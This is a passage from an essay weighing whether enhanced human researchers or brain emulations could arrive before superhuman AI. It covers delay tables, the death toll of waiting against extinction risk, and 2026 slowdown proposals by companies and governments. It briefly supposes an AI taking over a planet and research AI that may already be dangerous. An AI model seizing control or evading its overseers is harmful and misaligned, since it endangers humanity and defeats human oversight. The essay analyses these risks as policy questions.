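| What should come first | AI otherwise in 2028 | AI otherwise in 2035 | AI otherwise in 2050 |
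|---|---|---|---|
| A human emulation (2048) | 20 years | 13 years | no delay |
| Researchers from embryo selection today (2052) | 24 years | 17 years | 2 years |
| Researchers from repeated selection (2062) | 34 years | 27 years | 12 years |

These are minimum delays, because they exclude the time enhanced researchers would then need to solve the control problem. The option in the middle row would also help little, because the gain from today's embryo selection is so small. A plan that relies on people far more intelligent than today's best researchers needs the option in the bottom row, unless a treatment for adults arrives sooner. Schons's date for emulation could also be decades too early.

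Amodei's extra year or two would change the order only if the technologies were already due to arrive at nearly the same time. A slowdown that stopped short of a halt would also have to be drastic. If superhuman AI is five years away, developers would have to work at a fifth of their present pace to make it take 25.

Supporters of the other orders have several replies. Yudkowsky wants a halt that lasts as long as necessary, and in 2023 he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more. On that estimate, superhuman AI would have to be delayed for decades anyway, and enhanced people could join the safety work before it was finished.

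AI might also take longer than its developers expect, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests. Enhancement would matter most in that case, and it costs little compared with AI, so it would be a useful precaution even without a halt.

Nobody has a treatment for adults yet, but one would avoid the wait for children to grow up. If it were ready in 2036 and AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, the delay to AI would be eight years plus the time the treatment took to work.

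Supporters of emulation could let AI do much of the work. Developers would stop at AI that was very good at research but not yet superhuman, and use it to finish brain emulation before developing more capable AI. The 2026 memo on emulation estimated that this would take more than 12 months, which sounds close to Amodei's extra year or two, but AI that was not yet superhuman would probably need longer. Developers would also have to stop when continuing was most profitable, and the AI they relied on might already be dangerous.

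### The cost of waiting

If superhuman AI would cure diseases, people could die because it was delayed. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. According to *Superintelligence 27*, someone who counts only the interests of people alive today will tend to favour speed, since all of them are likely to die within about a century without better technology.

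On this view, a slowdown would have to save more people than die because of it. About 62 million people die each year, out of 8.3 billion. If we assume, very generously, that superhuman AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 62 million deaths, or 0.75% of everyone alive. The delay would therefore have to reduce the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A two-year delay would have to reduce it by 1.5 points, a 24-year delay by about 18, and a 34-year delay by about 25.

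So a short slowdown is easy to justify even for someone who ignores future generations, provided that developers use the time well. If AI carried a 30% risk of extinction, a 34-year wait would have to remove most of that risk to be justified. The required reductions would be smaller if AI prevented fewer deaths, or if fewer people died during the delay because medicine could extend life without AI. For someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live, a much smaller reduction in risk could justify waiting decades.

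Other disasters could happen during the wait. In the example with a 30% risk from AI, suppose that waiting 24 years for enhanced people would reduce that risk to 20%. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carried a combined risk of 0.1% a year, the total would be about 22%, and waiting would be clearly safer. At 1% a year, the total would be 37%, and waiting would be riskier than going ahead. The break-even point is just under 0.6% a year.

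*Superintelligence 27* includes an argument that these other dangers may be larger than Bostrom thought. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, so something seems to stop nearly all planets from producing one that spreads across space. An AI that took over a planet would probably spread too, and astronomers might notice it. So if most civilisations destroy themselves, they probably do it by some means other than AI. This is weak evidence, because the obstacle may be one that humanity has already passed. For example, life might hardly ever begin.

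### What governments and companies have agreed

Amodei's September plan had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, democratic countries would coordinate the pace of AI, and those countries would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, profit-seeking and Trump's opposition were all obstacles.

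Governments were much less enthusiastic. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Two weeks after Amodei's essay, the United States and China did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves.

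The US Treasury secretary said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Trump said he opposed any global rules that would "stifle" the technology. In any case, an agreement about military decisions would not affect the pace of AI research.

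On 30 November several leaders called for stronger measures. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor, and said that Anthropic had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. At 90 days per model, the delays would add up to 24 years only after nearly 100 models. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as companies proved their safeguards. Both plans would make AI development more careful, but neither would let another route to smarter-than-human intelligence go first.

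On the same day, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a piece his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027, but its leaders do not meet until November of that year. As of early December 2026, no law or binding agreement required anyone to slow down.

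Only a ban would come close to what supporters of enhancement need. In September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). He plans to revive it in January 2027. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the permanent ban would cover AI that exceeds a human brain at most functions or that could threaten humanity. Executives who broke the law could spend decades in prison. Regulators would first need a way to tell when a model met either condition. Even then, companies outside the United States could continue, so superintelligent AI could still be developed before either of the other routes succeeded.
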